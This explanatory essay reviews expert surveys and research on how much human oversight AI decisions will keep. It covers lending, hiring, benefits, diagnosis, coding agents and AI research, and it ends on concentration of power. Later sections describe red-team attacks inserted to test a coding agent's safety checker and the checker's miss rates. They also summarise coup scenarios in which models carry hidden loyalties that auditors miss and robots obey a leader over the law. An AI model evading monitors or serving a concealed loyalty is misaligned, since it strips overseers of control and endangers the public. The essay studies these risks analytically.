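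One possible explanation, which would be very relevant to human oversight, is that the researchers expect people to keep machines out of certain jobs long after the machines could do them. The blog post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* considers this idea and otherwise finds it baffling that such capable machines would go unused for generations. If the idea is right, the decades between the two dates would measure how long experts expect people to keep authority after machines surpass them.

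The question doesn't support that reading, though. In the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. A law requiring judges to be human should therefore not have affected a careful answer. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction, but AI Impacts doesn't claim to know why the gap is so large, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the latest round still find it unclear.

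It seems more likely that people estimate the date for whatever the wording brings to mind. "Every task" may make them think of discrete problems like those AI researchers use to test their systems, while "every occupation" may make them think of jobs such as nurse, plumber and priest.

Whatever the cause, the same problem can affect questions about oversight. "Will software be able to make every decision a loan officer makes?" and "Will the work of loan officers be fully automatable?" sound like the same question, but this evidence suggests that experts with similar beliefs could give answers decades apart. The 2022 wording included "designed", "easily" and "most", so its phrasing could affect answers in more ways than that of either AI Impacts question.

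### Extinction or lasting disempowerment

In the most quoted AI Impacts question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In December 2024 the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio. Across this question and two variants, 51% of the researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

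The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces the spread of answers from a December 2024 survey whose date and median match this one. A quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". That is a little overstated, but an average of such answers certainly shouldn't be treated as a consensus.

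"Disempowerment" here means that humanity as a whole permanently loses power, on a scale comparable to extinction. If software refused most loans and nobody opened the files, that would not qualify as long as voters could still change the rules. A researcher could therefore answer 0% and still expect minimal oversight of everyday decisions, or answer 30% with extinction in mind and have no particular view about loans. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a Swedish news item, describes a newspaper poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts that has a similar problem. The poll defines humanity's downfall as either extinction before 2050 or a comparable lasting loss of human control over the future. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, while others thought it low or impossible to estimate. The answers don't separate the risk of extinction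 from the risk of losing control.

Wording affected these answers too. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers the general question and others about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The narrower event can't be more likely than the general one, because losing control is only one way AI could lead to such an outcome (people could also use a system they fully control to cause it). Yet the narrower question received higher estimates, with a median of 10% against 5% and a mean of 19.4% against 16.2%, probably because naming a mechanism made the danger easier to picture.

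Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* carried a more basic objection to the 2023 round, that asking for a probability of extinction itself promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. This objection has some merit, because a respondent who has never thought about the subject will hesitate to write zero, and 5% is a natural way to say "unlikely". Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. The two findings are compatible, because a person can think a disaster 10% likely and still worry more about something else, but the open question is a better guide to what researchers worry about.

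The 2024 round had similar results. AI Impacts asked respondents about scenarios over the next 30 years, and 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread. The share was 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and about 70% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, which is a loss of control to other people. It was 46% for a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals.

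Who answers a survey can affect the results even more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that put a version of the general question to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject. Before the event, their median answer fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Self-selection doesn't account for all of that difference, because the Harvard survey also added a qualification about development going unimpeded, offered ranges where the researchers had typed in a number, and took place more than two years later. Even so, a roughly tenfold difference is a reason not to treat an opt-in survey about AI as a sample of experts in general.

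Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, covers a small poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in early October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. About 30% thought it very plausible that an AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. This is the most recent survey of researchers' views, but the questions were about danger and timing, so the results don't show who respondents expect to make decisions.

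### Is there a trend?

Pew and Elon asked about related subjects several times before 2022. In a canvassing published in 2017, respondents split almost evenly on whether the overall effect of algorithms on people and society would be good or bad. In 2018 they chose between two futures for 2030, one in which AI leaves most people better off and one in which it reduces human autonomy so much that most people are not better off. Neither option suited respondents who expected people to be richer and healthier but less autonomous. In a canvassing published in 2021, respondents were asked whether most AI systems would follow ethical principles focused on the public good by 2030, and about two-thirds said no.

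| Answers collected | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,302 people, Pew and Elon canvassing | Will algorithms do more good or more harm overall? | 38% more good, 37% more harm, 25% about even |
| 2018 | 979 people, Pew and Elon canvassing | Will AI leave most people better off by 2030? | 63% yes, 37% no |
| 2020 | 602 people, Pew and Elon canvassing | Will most AI systems follow ethical principles focused on the public good by 2030? | 68% no, 32% yes |
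| 2022 | 540 people, Pew and Elon canvassing | Will developers design AI so that people can easily control most tech-aided decisions by 2035? | 56% no, 44% yes |
| October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers, Grace and colleagues | By when is there a 50% chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply? How likely is extinction or lasting disempowerment? | 2047; median 5% |
| August–October 2024 | 1,013 US-based AI experts, McClain and colleagues | Do you want more control over how AI is used in your life? | 57% yes |
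| December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers, as Portfolio reports | As in October 2023 | 2042; median 10% |
| Winter 2024–25 | About 300 people, Elon canvassing | Will AI change individual agency for better or worse by 2035? | More said worse than better |
| Winter 2025–26 | 386 people, Anderson and Rainie | How much of human activity and decision-making will AI influence, guide or control once it is significantly more advanced? | 56% nearly all or most, 24% nearly half |

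The canvassings don't show whether experts are losing confidence over time. The share of gloomy answers was 37% in 2016 and 2018, 68% in 2020 and 56% in 2022, but the questions changed each time, from the net effect of algorithms to general wellbeing, ethics and design, and so did the people who chose to answer. The 2022 question about control has apparently never been repeated, so it can't show a trend either.

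AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all of its questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. The date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, about 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The time until that date shrank from 45 years to 18, a much larger drop than the eight years that passed between the first and last surveys. This doesn't fit well with moving horizon bias, a pattern sceptics often point to, in which forecasters place human-level AI some 15 to 25 years ahead whenever someone asks them.

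Part of the jump between 2022 and 2023 could reflect a change in who was asked, since AI Impacts had about 700 respondents from two venues in 2022 and 2,778 from six venues in 2023. The 2023 and 2024 rounds both drew on six venues, so the five-year shift between them is less likely to reflect such a change. Researchers do seem to expect very capable machines sooner than they used to.

The apparent doubling of the risk estimate, from a median of 5% to 10% in 14 months, is less reliable. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so few answers lie between 5% and 10%, and a small change in responses can move the median from one to the other. In 2024, 51% of respondents across the three versions of the question chose 10% or above. If two or three in every hundred had given a lower figure instead, the median would have been below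 10%.

The surveys provide fairly good evidence of one trend, but it concerns what machines will be able to do, not whether people will still check their decisions. Earlier dates leave less time for laws and working habits to adapt, which may favour the "no" side of the 2022 vote. However, oversight doesn't depend only on capability, since a bank can keep a loan officer in charge of a system that is better than she is or remove her from one that is worse.

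## Which decisions do experts expect to run without a person checking each one?

Several respondents to the 2022 canvassing expected software to take over some decisions and people to keep others. Jon Lebkowsky, a digital strategist whose answer Pew Research Center printed with those of the "yes" voters, thought software might effectively automate market selection, cosmetics and programme offerings. He expected people to keep decisions that affect life and health, with advice from AI, because "we really don't know all the parameters of 'good judgment'". The political scientist Melissa Michelson likewise expected machines to handle routine choices and people to handle complex ones.

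Raymond Perrault, who directed the AI Center at SRI International from 1988 to 2017, wrote in an essay published by Pew Research Center that human control matters more when a system is more likely to be wrong and when a bad decision has worse consequences. One way to apply this is to multiply the chance of a mistake by the harm it would do. Suppose software wrongly refuses one overdraft in 100, and each mistake costs the customer £20. The average loss is 20p per decision, which is less than a bank officer's wages for the two minutes it takes to check one. If software misses one tumour in 100 scans, the average harm per scan outweighs the cost of two minutes of a doctor's time.

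The result depends on who estimates the harm. A bank may regard a refused overdraft as a £20 inconvenience, but a customer whose rent payment bounces could lose her flat. Henry Brady, another political scientist, expected a long dispute over what counts as a "key decision". That seems right, since an organisation that wants to automate a decision has a good reason to call it routine.

The futurist Mike Liebhold expected full autonomy only in well-managed applications, so his forecast depends on the setting as well as the stakes. Perrault similarly doubted that self-driving cars would operate at scale outside controlled conditions until highly reliable AI systems were available. Sam Lehman-Wilzig's forecast, described earlier, doesn't fit this pattern, because he expected people to keep control of their personal AI assistants but not of public policy.

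### Credit and hiring

Perrault could see people delegating many investment decisions to software, especially simple ones, but couldn't see an AI system ever deciding which house someone should buy. He expected software to support choices about employment without making them. This implies that people would make large decisions themselves, with advice from software, and would at most supervise the software when it makes small investments.

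However, these are decisions that people make for themselves. Lenders and employers make decisions about other people, such as who gets a mortgage or a job interview. Perrault's forecast does not rule out software making those decisions in 2035, so a buyer could choose her own house and then have software refuse her the loan.

Andre Brock, who studies digital media at Georgia Tech, expected institutions' automated decision-making in 2035 to "largely resemble the robo-signing foreclosure courts of the 2020s", with algorithms that serve corporate profit built into legal procedures. Robo-signing became notorious in the United States around 2010, when bank employees signed large numbers of foreclosure documents without checking the files behind them. The comparison implies that human oversight would be nominal, since the signatures on those documents made it look as if the banks had approved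 each case individually.

The UK finance figures cited earlier are consistent with either forecast. Very few automated uses were fully autonomous, so lenders seem to rarely remove people altogether, but the people who remain could include both careful officers and robo-signers.

In hiring, a recruiter can make every appointment herself and still leave most rejections to software. Suppose 500 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and the recruiter reads the top 20 applications. She decides on those 20 with the software's advice, but nobody reads the other 480. The employer can still truthfully say that a human chose the new employee. A forecast about "hiring decisions" needs to specify whether it includes these rejections.

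### Public benefits

Perrault thought governments could save a lot of money and improve fairness by automating tax collection. He didn't expect it to happen within 15 years, because a large part of the population wants to minimise government and he saw little political will. His reasoning may not apply to benefits, because a government that wants fewer employees has a reason to automate welfare claims even if it doesn't want to collect taxes more efficiently.

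Greg Sherwin of Singularity University predicted that the owners of algorithms would presume people guilty, and that not being flagged by the software would serve as "a kind of machine-generated alibi". His point was general, but welfare offices could easily check for fraud this way. Software would score every claim, pay the unflagged ones immediately, and send the rest to an officer. There would be little human oversight overall, although flagged claimants might get a full review.

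Such a system can treat many honest people as suspects even when the software is fairly accurate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the software flags 60 of these along with 240 honest ones. It clears more than 97% of the honest claims, yet four out of five claims it flags are honest. The officer reads 300 files instead of 10,000, and she doesn't see the 40 fraudulent claims that the software missed.

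Canada's directive, described earlier, has allowed software to decide alone in lower-impact cases, so at least one government accepts the arrangement in principle. But permission to automate is weak evidence about practice, and it doesn't show how many benefit claims are now processed without an officer opening them.

### Medical diagnosis

Perrault named medical diagnostics and weapons as areas where humans have ultimate control over decisions that AI suggests. He expected AI support for health care to keep increasing, but couldn't see life-and-death health decisions ever being fully automatic. Read strictly, his forecast implies that a person would at least have to approve each serious diagnosis.

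One exception already existed when he wrote. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and gives a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, while those with a negative result come back later for another screening. If the software misses something, a doctor may never look at that photograph.

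The example shows how a diagnosis can be partly automated without anyone handing over the whole decision. Perrault could reasonably reply that this is screening, and that a specialist still decides on treatment, but software selects which cases doctors get to decide.

### How people use coding agents

Jamais Cascio expected AI to take charge wherever acting first brings an overwhelming advantage, "with likely diminishing amounts of human guidance over time". This implies that people will move from approving each of an AI agent's decisions towards supervising the agent, and perhaps eventually stop supervising it.

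The best measurements come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The paper analysed millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

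Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent, from approving each step (Baum and Laux's "gate") to watching and intervening (their "switch").

That interpretation is plausible, but the figures don't prove it, because people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting or more skilled from the start. People also interrupt for reasons other than preventing a mistake. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

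Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls (individual actions that agents take through other software) from products that businesses and developers build on Claude. About 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, the opposite of what one would expect from Michelson's division between routine and complex choices. This doesn't refute Perrault, because a complex task isn't necessarily a consequential one. Still, people seem to be least involved in the work that is hardest to follow, probably because it has too many steps to approve one by one.

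These figures are very uncertain. Claude itself classified the tool calls, and Anthropic saw each call in isolation, so Anthropic could have missed a person who reviewed the finished work. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. The data also include agents that traded cryptocurrency with a high degree of independence and agents that retrieved patients' medical records under much closer instruction. Both fit Perrault's expectations, although some of the trades may have been simulated, and retrieving a record is very different from making a diagnosis.

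Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each user message set off about ten actions, so a typical session of about four exchanges involved roughly 40 actions, as many as the imaginary lender's agent takes on one loan application.

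This division between goals and methods describes coding agents better than the division between complex and routine decisions. The findings probably understate how much people delegate, because the researchers excluded sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from August 2026 new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would no longer ask the user to approve each action unless the user had chosen another setting. A separate program checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

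Anthropic argued that approval had become a habit. Users accepted 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work. A quarter of interactive sessions already began with permission checks switched off. Most commands are safe and a careful person would approve them, so the 97% doesn't prove carelessness. Users can also reject a plan they dislike without thinking it dangerous. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer, although it reports that its checker caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did.

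The new default affects how the earlier figures can be interpreted. Users had case-by-case approval in February unless they opted out, but in August many of them had to turn it back on. The share of actions that people approve individually can therefore fall sharply without any user changing her mind about oversight. The new default also exposes a problem with the 2022 question. A user can return to manual approval by pressing two keys, so Claude Code arguably lets her "easily be in control" even if nobody approves most of its actions.

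### Delegating AI research

AI companies have begun to publish how much of their own research they delegate to agents. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic rated research tasks on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The table combines Raj's figures with the description of full autonomy in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and the shares in its first two rows were calculated by subtraction.

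| Automation level (AL) | Division of work | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | From no AI involvement to less than "collaborates" | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises | 26% |
| AL5, full autonomy | AI finds a problem, works out and tests a solution, and deploys it without a human | None |

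The index measures who does the work more than how closely anyone checks it. Suppose one researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run failed, then reads every change it makes. Another gives the same instruction but looks only at the final result. Both tasks could count as AL4, although the first researcher keeps far more control. The 26% figure could therefore reflect close supervision or little more than a glance at the outcome.

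OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which people still set the company's research priorities, choose which ideas and findings to follow up, and have the final word on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for each human workday. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

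High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text OpenAI's agents produced. This is weaker evidence for the company's statement than it seems, because plans are short. An agent could propose an experiment in 100 words and then write 10,000 lines of code to run it. If a researcher accepted the proposal without much thought, the agent would have greatly influenced the direction of research with very little planning text.

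OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that can work under human supervision. Anthropic has described a scenario in which AI makes research much more efficient and humans keep control of its direction, and The Decoder reports that the company sees itself on this path. In that scenario, 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each person would then be responsible for as much work as 100 to 1,000 people do now, which would make it hard to approve each decision individually.

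Both companies' figures are self-reported. Anthropic based its ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already concluded that an earlier Anthropic survey of how staff used its models was of little value as evidence about the overall level of risk because of its size and framing. The companies also have incentives both to report high figures, which impress investors, and to say that people remain in charge, which reassures regulators.

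METR later reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff, between August and October 2026, and found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not replacements, according to the Argentine news report *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (Diario Popular). In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

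This is consistent with the index, where most of the work is collaborative. But in the published version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the finding. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give several outside organisations access to its systems and data comparable to that of its own employees.

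### From approval to exceptions and sampling

According to Raj, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. At ten seconds per decision, checking them all would take about 2.8 million hours, which is a month of full-time work for more than 17,000 people. No company would hire that many reviewers for one set of agents, and the work would be so tedious that few reviewers would pay attention for long. Cascio thought that one of machines' main advantages over people was that they don't get bored.

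Speed adds to the pressure to reduce human checks. Anthropic found that its agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. As Claude writes more of the company's code, human review has become the main constraint. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps only until the remaining parts take up most of the time.

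Suppose a programmer takes eight hours to write a change and a colleague takes two hours to review it. If an agent writes the change in half an hour, the total falls from ten hours to two and a half, and review takes up 80% of it. Even an agent that wrote code instantly couldn't bring the total below two hours. In general, if review takes a share *r* of the original time and nobody speeds it up, the process can become at most 1/*r* times faster, or five times faster in this example. A company that wants to go faster than that has to review less or automate the review.

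This argument is stronger in some areas than others. A trading program that waited for approval would miss its target price, and an agent that stops for approval at each of 40 steps is barely worth using. But a mortgage applicant or benefit claimant can usually wait a day for an officer. In those areas, the pressure to remove human checks comes mainly from the cost of staff, which an organisation could choose to pay.

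People who stop approving each action can still set the goals, handle cases that software can't settle, and read a sample of the rest. Anthropic's staff already spend more time on this kind of work. Business Today reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

Anthropic also uses software to check its agents. Raj reports that one program checks every action before the agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 in August. Another examines transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further review. The software selects about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, for a human to see. By the definition used here, this is minimal oversight of individual actions, even though software checks all of them.

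The weakness of relying on a monitor is that it can miss problems. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions to test Claude Code's checker. The checker missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. These attacks were designed to be hard to detect, so the checker probably misses a smaller share in ordinary use. But a person who sees only the cases that a monitor escalates can't tell how many it missed. Neil Davies, another respondent in 2022, called this an enduring problem with large autonomous systems, in which "mistakes get buried" and people can't learn from them.

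Checking a random sample of the actions that the monitor allowed would help a reviewer estimate how often it misses errors. If she checks *n* actions and finds no errors, she can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. After 300 clean results, the rate is probably under 1%, but 1% of a billion actions is ten million. To show that errors are rarer than one in 47,000, she would need about 141,000 clean results, which would take 4,700 hours to review at two minutes each.

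Sampling therefore finds common mistakes well but is bad at ruling out rare disasters. It still makes sense for a person to approve decisions beforehand when a mistake could destroy a company's data, provided there are few enough to examine properly. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to the live systems their customers depend on, which is close to the rule Perrault proposed in 2022.

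## Why do many experts expect control to pass to a technical elite?

The largest share of respondents to the 2022 canvassing discussed powerful companies and governments running the dominant tools, according to Pew Research Center. Peter Lunenfeld, a professor of design and media arts at UCLA, thought AI was less likely to take control by itself than to be "taken control of from the start by already existing power structures".

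The technical elite is the small group that owns, builds or commands the dominant systems: company leaders, engineers, and the states that direct them.

### The argument

Four answers that Pew Research Center printed supply the premises between them.

1. **A few companies and governments own or direct the dominant systems.** Greg Sherwin expected history to repeat itself, with the people who own and control the algorithms gaining "exploitative powers over labor, markets and other humans".
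2. **The owners gain by steering users.** Christopher Savage, a specialist in law and regulation in Washington, accepted that a good AI system could help people decide rationally in their own interest. But he suspected that most systems would come from organisations that want to push people's decisions in a particular direction.
3. **Developers build the systems for central operation, and users understand them too poorly to direct them.** Alan Mutter, a former Silicon Valley chief executive, expected the machines "and the people who run them" to control the outcomes. He thought most of the public wouldn't know who built a system, how it worked or what data went into it.
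4. **The people affected have little means of exit or appeal.** Alejandro Pisanty, a professor of internet and information society in Mexico, expected companies and governments to cooperate and struggle over the technology, with citizens having very little influence on the choices.
5. **So control gathers at the top.**

The conclusion depends most on whether people can go to another provider. Suppose a lender's software shows every applicant the loan that earns the lender the most interest. The applicant can't inspect the software, so she doesn't know it is steering her. But if 40 other lenders use different software, she can compare offers, and the lender has little power over her. If one supplier provides the software for nearly all of them, she gets much the same offer everywhere.

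Andrew Nachison, of the National Community Reinvestment Coalition in the US, thought new laws might let people see how algorithms had decided on their mortgages and insurance. But he expected that humans would never review most of these decisions, and that the people affected would have no say in them.

Gary Marchionini, an information scientist at the University of North Carolina, expected small companies to sell tools that give people some control, such as Freedom, an app that blocks services the user selects. But people who wanted to manage all the data flowing through their homes and phones would need help from companies like Apple, Alphabet and AT&T, and he doubted that these companies would give up the profits without regulation.

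None of this requires bad intentions. Daniel Berleant, another information scientist, pointed out that developers work to a list of requirements, so they won't provide human control unless it is on the list. Customers could insist on human control, as many "yes" voters hoped, but people also like convenience.

### Which humans are in control

J. Nathan Matias expected society in 2035 to keep delegating important decisions to a mixture of bureaucracy, digital records and automated rules. He asked which humans are in control, whether they understand what their systems do, whether they try to reduce the harm, and whether anyone will hold them accountable when the systems fail.

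Matias's question is better than the survey's because one can answer it for a particular system. When the lender's software refuses someone, one person has chosen the software, another has set the profit target, and a third has decided that nobody will read the file. Aram Sinnreich, a communication scholar at American University, suspected that institutions use AI partly to hide these choices so that nobody has to answer for the result.

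It also shows that "technical elite" is a slightly misleading name. Ben Waber, who runs a company that analyses workplace behaviour, wrote that leaders make the design decisions in companies and governments, and that "the humans with power within those organizations" will continue to control the systems. An engineer at the lender's supplier may choose how heavily the software weighs a missed payment, but an executive decides what the software is for and can replace the engineer. Engineers are seldom in charge, but they can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist, and an executive who needs them has to take that into account.

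People who predict control by an elite often run together three quite different outcomes.

| Outcome | Who can still change how the systems work | Position of a refused loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Company owners gain control | Executives and large shareholders | She depends on the company, because officials can't overrule it |
| States gain control | Rulers and the officials they trust | She can't escape by changing lenders, because the state directs them all |
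| No human group keeps control | Nobody, in practice | Even the lender's board can't afford to treat her differently |

### How a few people could seize a state

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, give the fullest account of how company leaders or rulers could take control. They start from the observation that even dictators need other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to sign. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left their posts because they wouldn't dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. (A third official did dismiss him, so refusal is a brake more than a barrier.)

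Advanced AI could remove that brake in three ways. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him, which Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system, so that it appears to serve an institution while working for another person. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

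A coup by a company's chief executive might go like this:

1. The company automates its AI research, so it needs few human researchers.
2. The chief executive keeps the most capable systems for himself, on grounds of security or productivity. The employees who might have objected no longer work on them.
3. He tells these systems to build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of models, which passes it on to the generation after that.
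4. The army and the government buy the new models. Their auditors have weaker AI than the company does and miss the secret loyalty.
5. When he gives the order, the army's robots obey him instead of their commanders.

A head of state wouldn't need the secrecy. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a military crisis creates pressure to replace soldiers with robots quickly, and the president argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority. Some of the robots then carry out an illegal order that soldiers might have refused. The president may not need many robots, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army didn't intervene.

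There is also a peaceful route, which Davidson and colleagues mention only in a footnote. A company with a monopoly on the best AI could grow faster than the rest of the economy until it owned most of the country's resources, without breaking any law. If the company starts with a share *s* of national output and grows at a yearly rate *g* while everything else grows at *h*, the time until it produces half of the total is:

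ln((1 − *s*)/*s*) / ln((1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*))

If the company starts with a 1% share and grows 50% a year while everyone else grows 3%, the answer is about 12 years. At 20% growth, it is about 30 years. These rates are illustrative, and the hard part is keeping the monopoly that long when competitors, tax authorities and courts all have reasons to end it.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the coup scenarios depend on AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2025. Their estimate of the AI workforce is also very uncertain. They calculate that one company could run between a million and 10 billion human-equivalent copies by 2030 if AI matched the human brain in efficiency. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power, and they think countermeasures could make the risk very low.

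The 2022 respondents were mostly predicting something milder than a coup. The owners in Sherwin's forecast can exploit workers and customers under an elected government, so he could be right even if an AI-enabled coup never becomes possible. The work on coups adds a reason to care about who inside an organisation can refuse orders, because a company that replaces its researchers with AI agents loses people who could refuse to do the work.

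### How everyone could lose control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which people lose influence because economies and governments stop needing them. This happens without anyone seizing power or AI systems plotting.

Institutions serve people partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people matters more. Companies need workers, and they sell to people who earn their money by working. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

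AI could weaken human control first in the economy. Suppose every lender would like to keep officers who read each file. If one lender removes them to cut costs and offers cheaper loans, the others have to follow or lose their customers. No board can reverse this alone, though every board may regret it. As the same thing happens in other industries, wages become a smaller part of national income, households have less to spend, and companies shift to selling whatever those who still have money will buy.

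Governments then collect more of their revenue from AI companies than from workers, which gives them less reason to keep citizens educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their people. Automated police and soldiers would also weaken the threat of revolt. Culture could change in a similar way, because ideas that badly harm their followers tend to die out with them, but ideas that AI systems produce and spread could survive without benefiting any human.

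These changes reinforce each other, because rich AI companies can lobby governments and shape public opinion. Obvious remedies can also backfire. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people live comfortably but have little influence, from an extreme one, in which they can't afford land, energy or food. They argue that the extreme outcome could end in human extinction.

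One objection is that somebody will still own the machines, and if the owners can switch them off, this is just another form of company control. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owning capital doesn't guarantee power when technology changes fast, and they cite a comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which lost its power to industrialists. The example supports them less than it seems to, since the industrialists were human too. Kulveit and colleagues make a better argument about competition. If an AI's business decisions are usually right, an owner who overrules them will lose to one who doesn't, so over time the successful owners will be those who don't interfere.

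*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another weak point in these scenarios. They assume that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their power, but progress needs chips, power stations, customers and public order. If AI put half the workforce out of a job while armies and power stations still needed people, voters and strikers would have the motive and the means to stop it. The main question is therefore whether the political reaction comes before machines can run without human labour.

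Kulveit and colleagues base their projection on incentives, and the figures they report show little sign of such a shift. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. A loss of human influence should show up in both figures, among other places.

### How concentrated is ownership?

All three outcomes become more likely if only a few organisations can build the most capable AI. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of market concentration, squares each firm's percentage share of a market and adds up the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

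How concentrated AI looks depends on what one counts. The table draws on three sources: Epoch AI's estimates of who owns the world's AI chips; *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains and industrial policy; and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| AI computing power owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 63% of the world total in early 2024, 71% at the end of 2025 |
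| Cloud services from the three largest providers | 63% of the market |
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | Index of about 490, like 20 equal firms |
| Frontier models released in 2025, by country | China 48%, US 41%, which gives an index of about 4,000 |
| Business relationships among companies supplying AI chips and computing power | Index of about 540, like 18 equal firms |
| Business relationships among AI model companies | Index of about 360, like 28 equal firms |

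The premise that a few bodies own the dominant systems is therefore well supported for computing power, but much less so for models. By country, though, model-making is extremely concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence* puts the index of concentration by country at over 5,500 for 2026, up from just under 3,000 in 2023, but the 2026 figure covers only 23 models released by July. The number of developers offers some reassurance about company power but not about state power, because nearly all of them are subject to the US or Chinese government.

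The last two rows need careful interpretation. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* describes the industry as highly concentrated and becoming more so, but its index value of 540 is low by the competition authorities' standard. The index counts relationships between companies, so a contract worth billions has the same weight as a small one. An index based on revenue would probably be higher.

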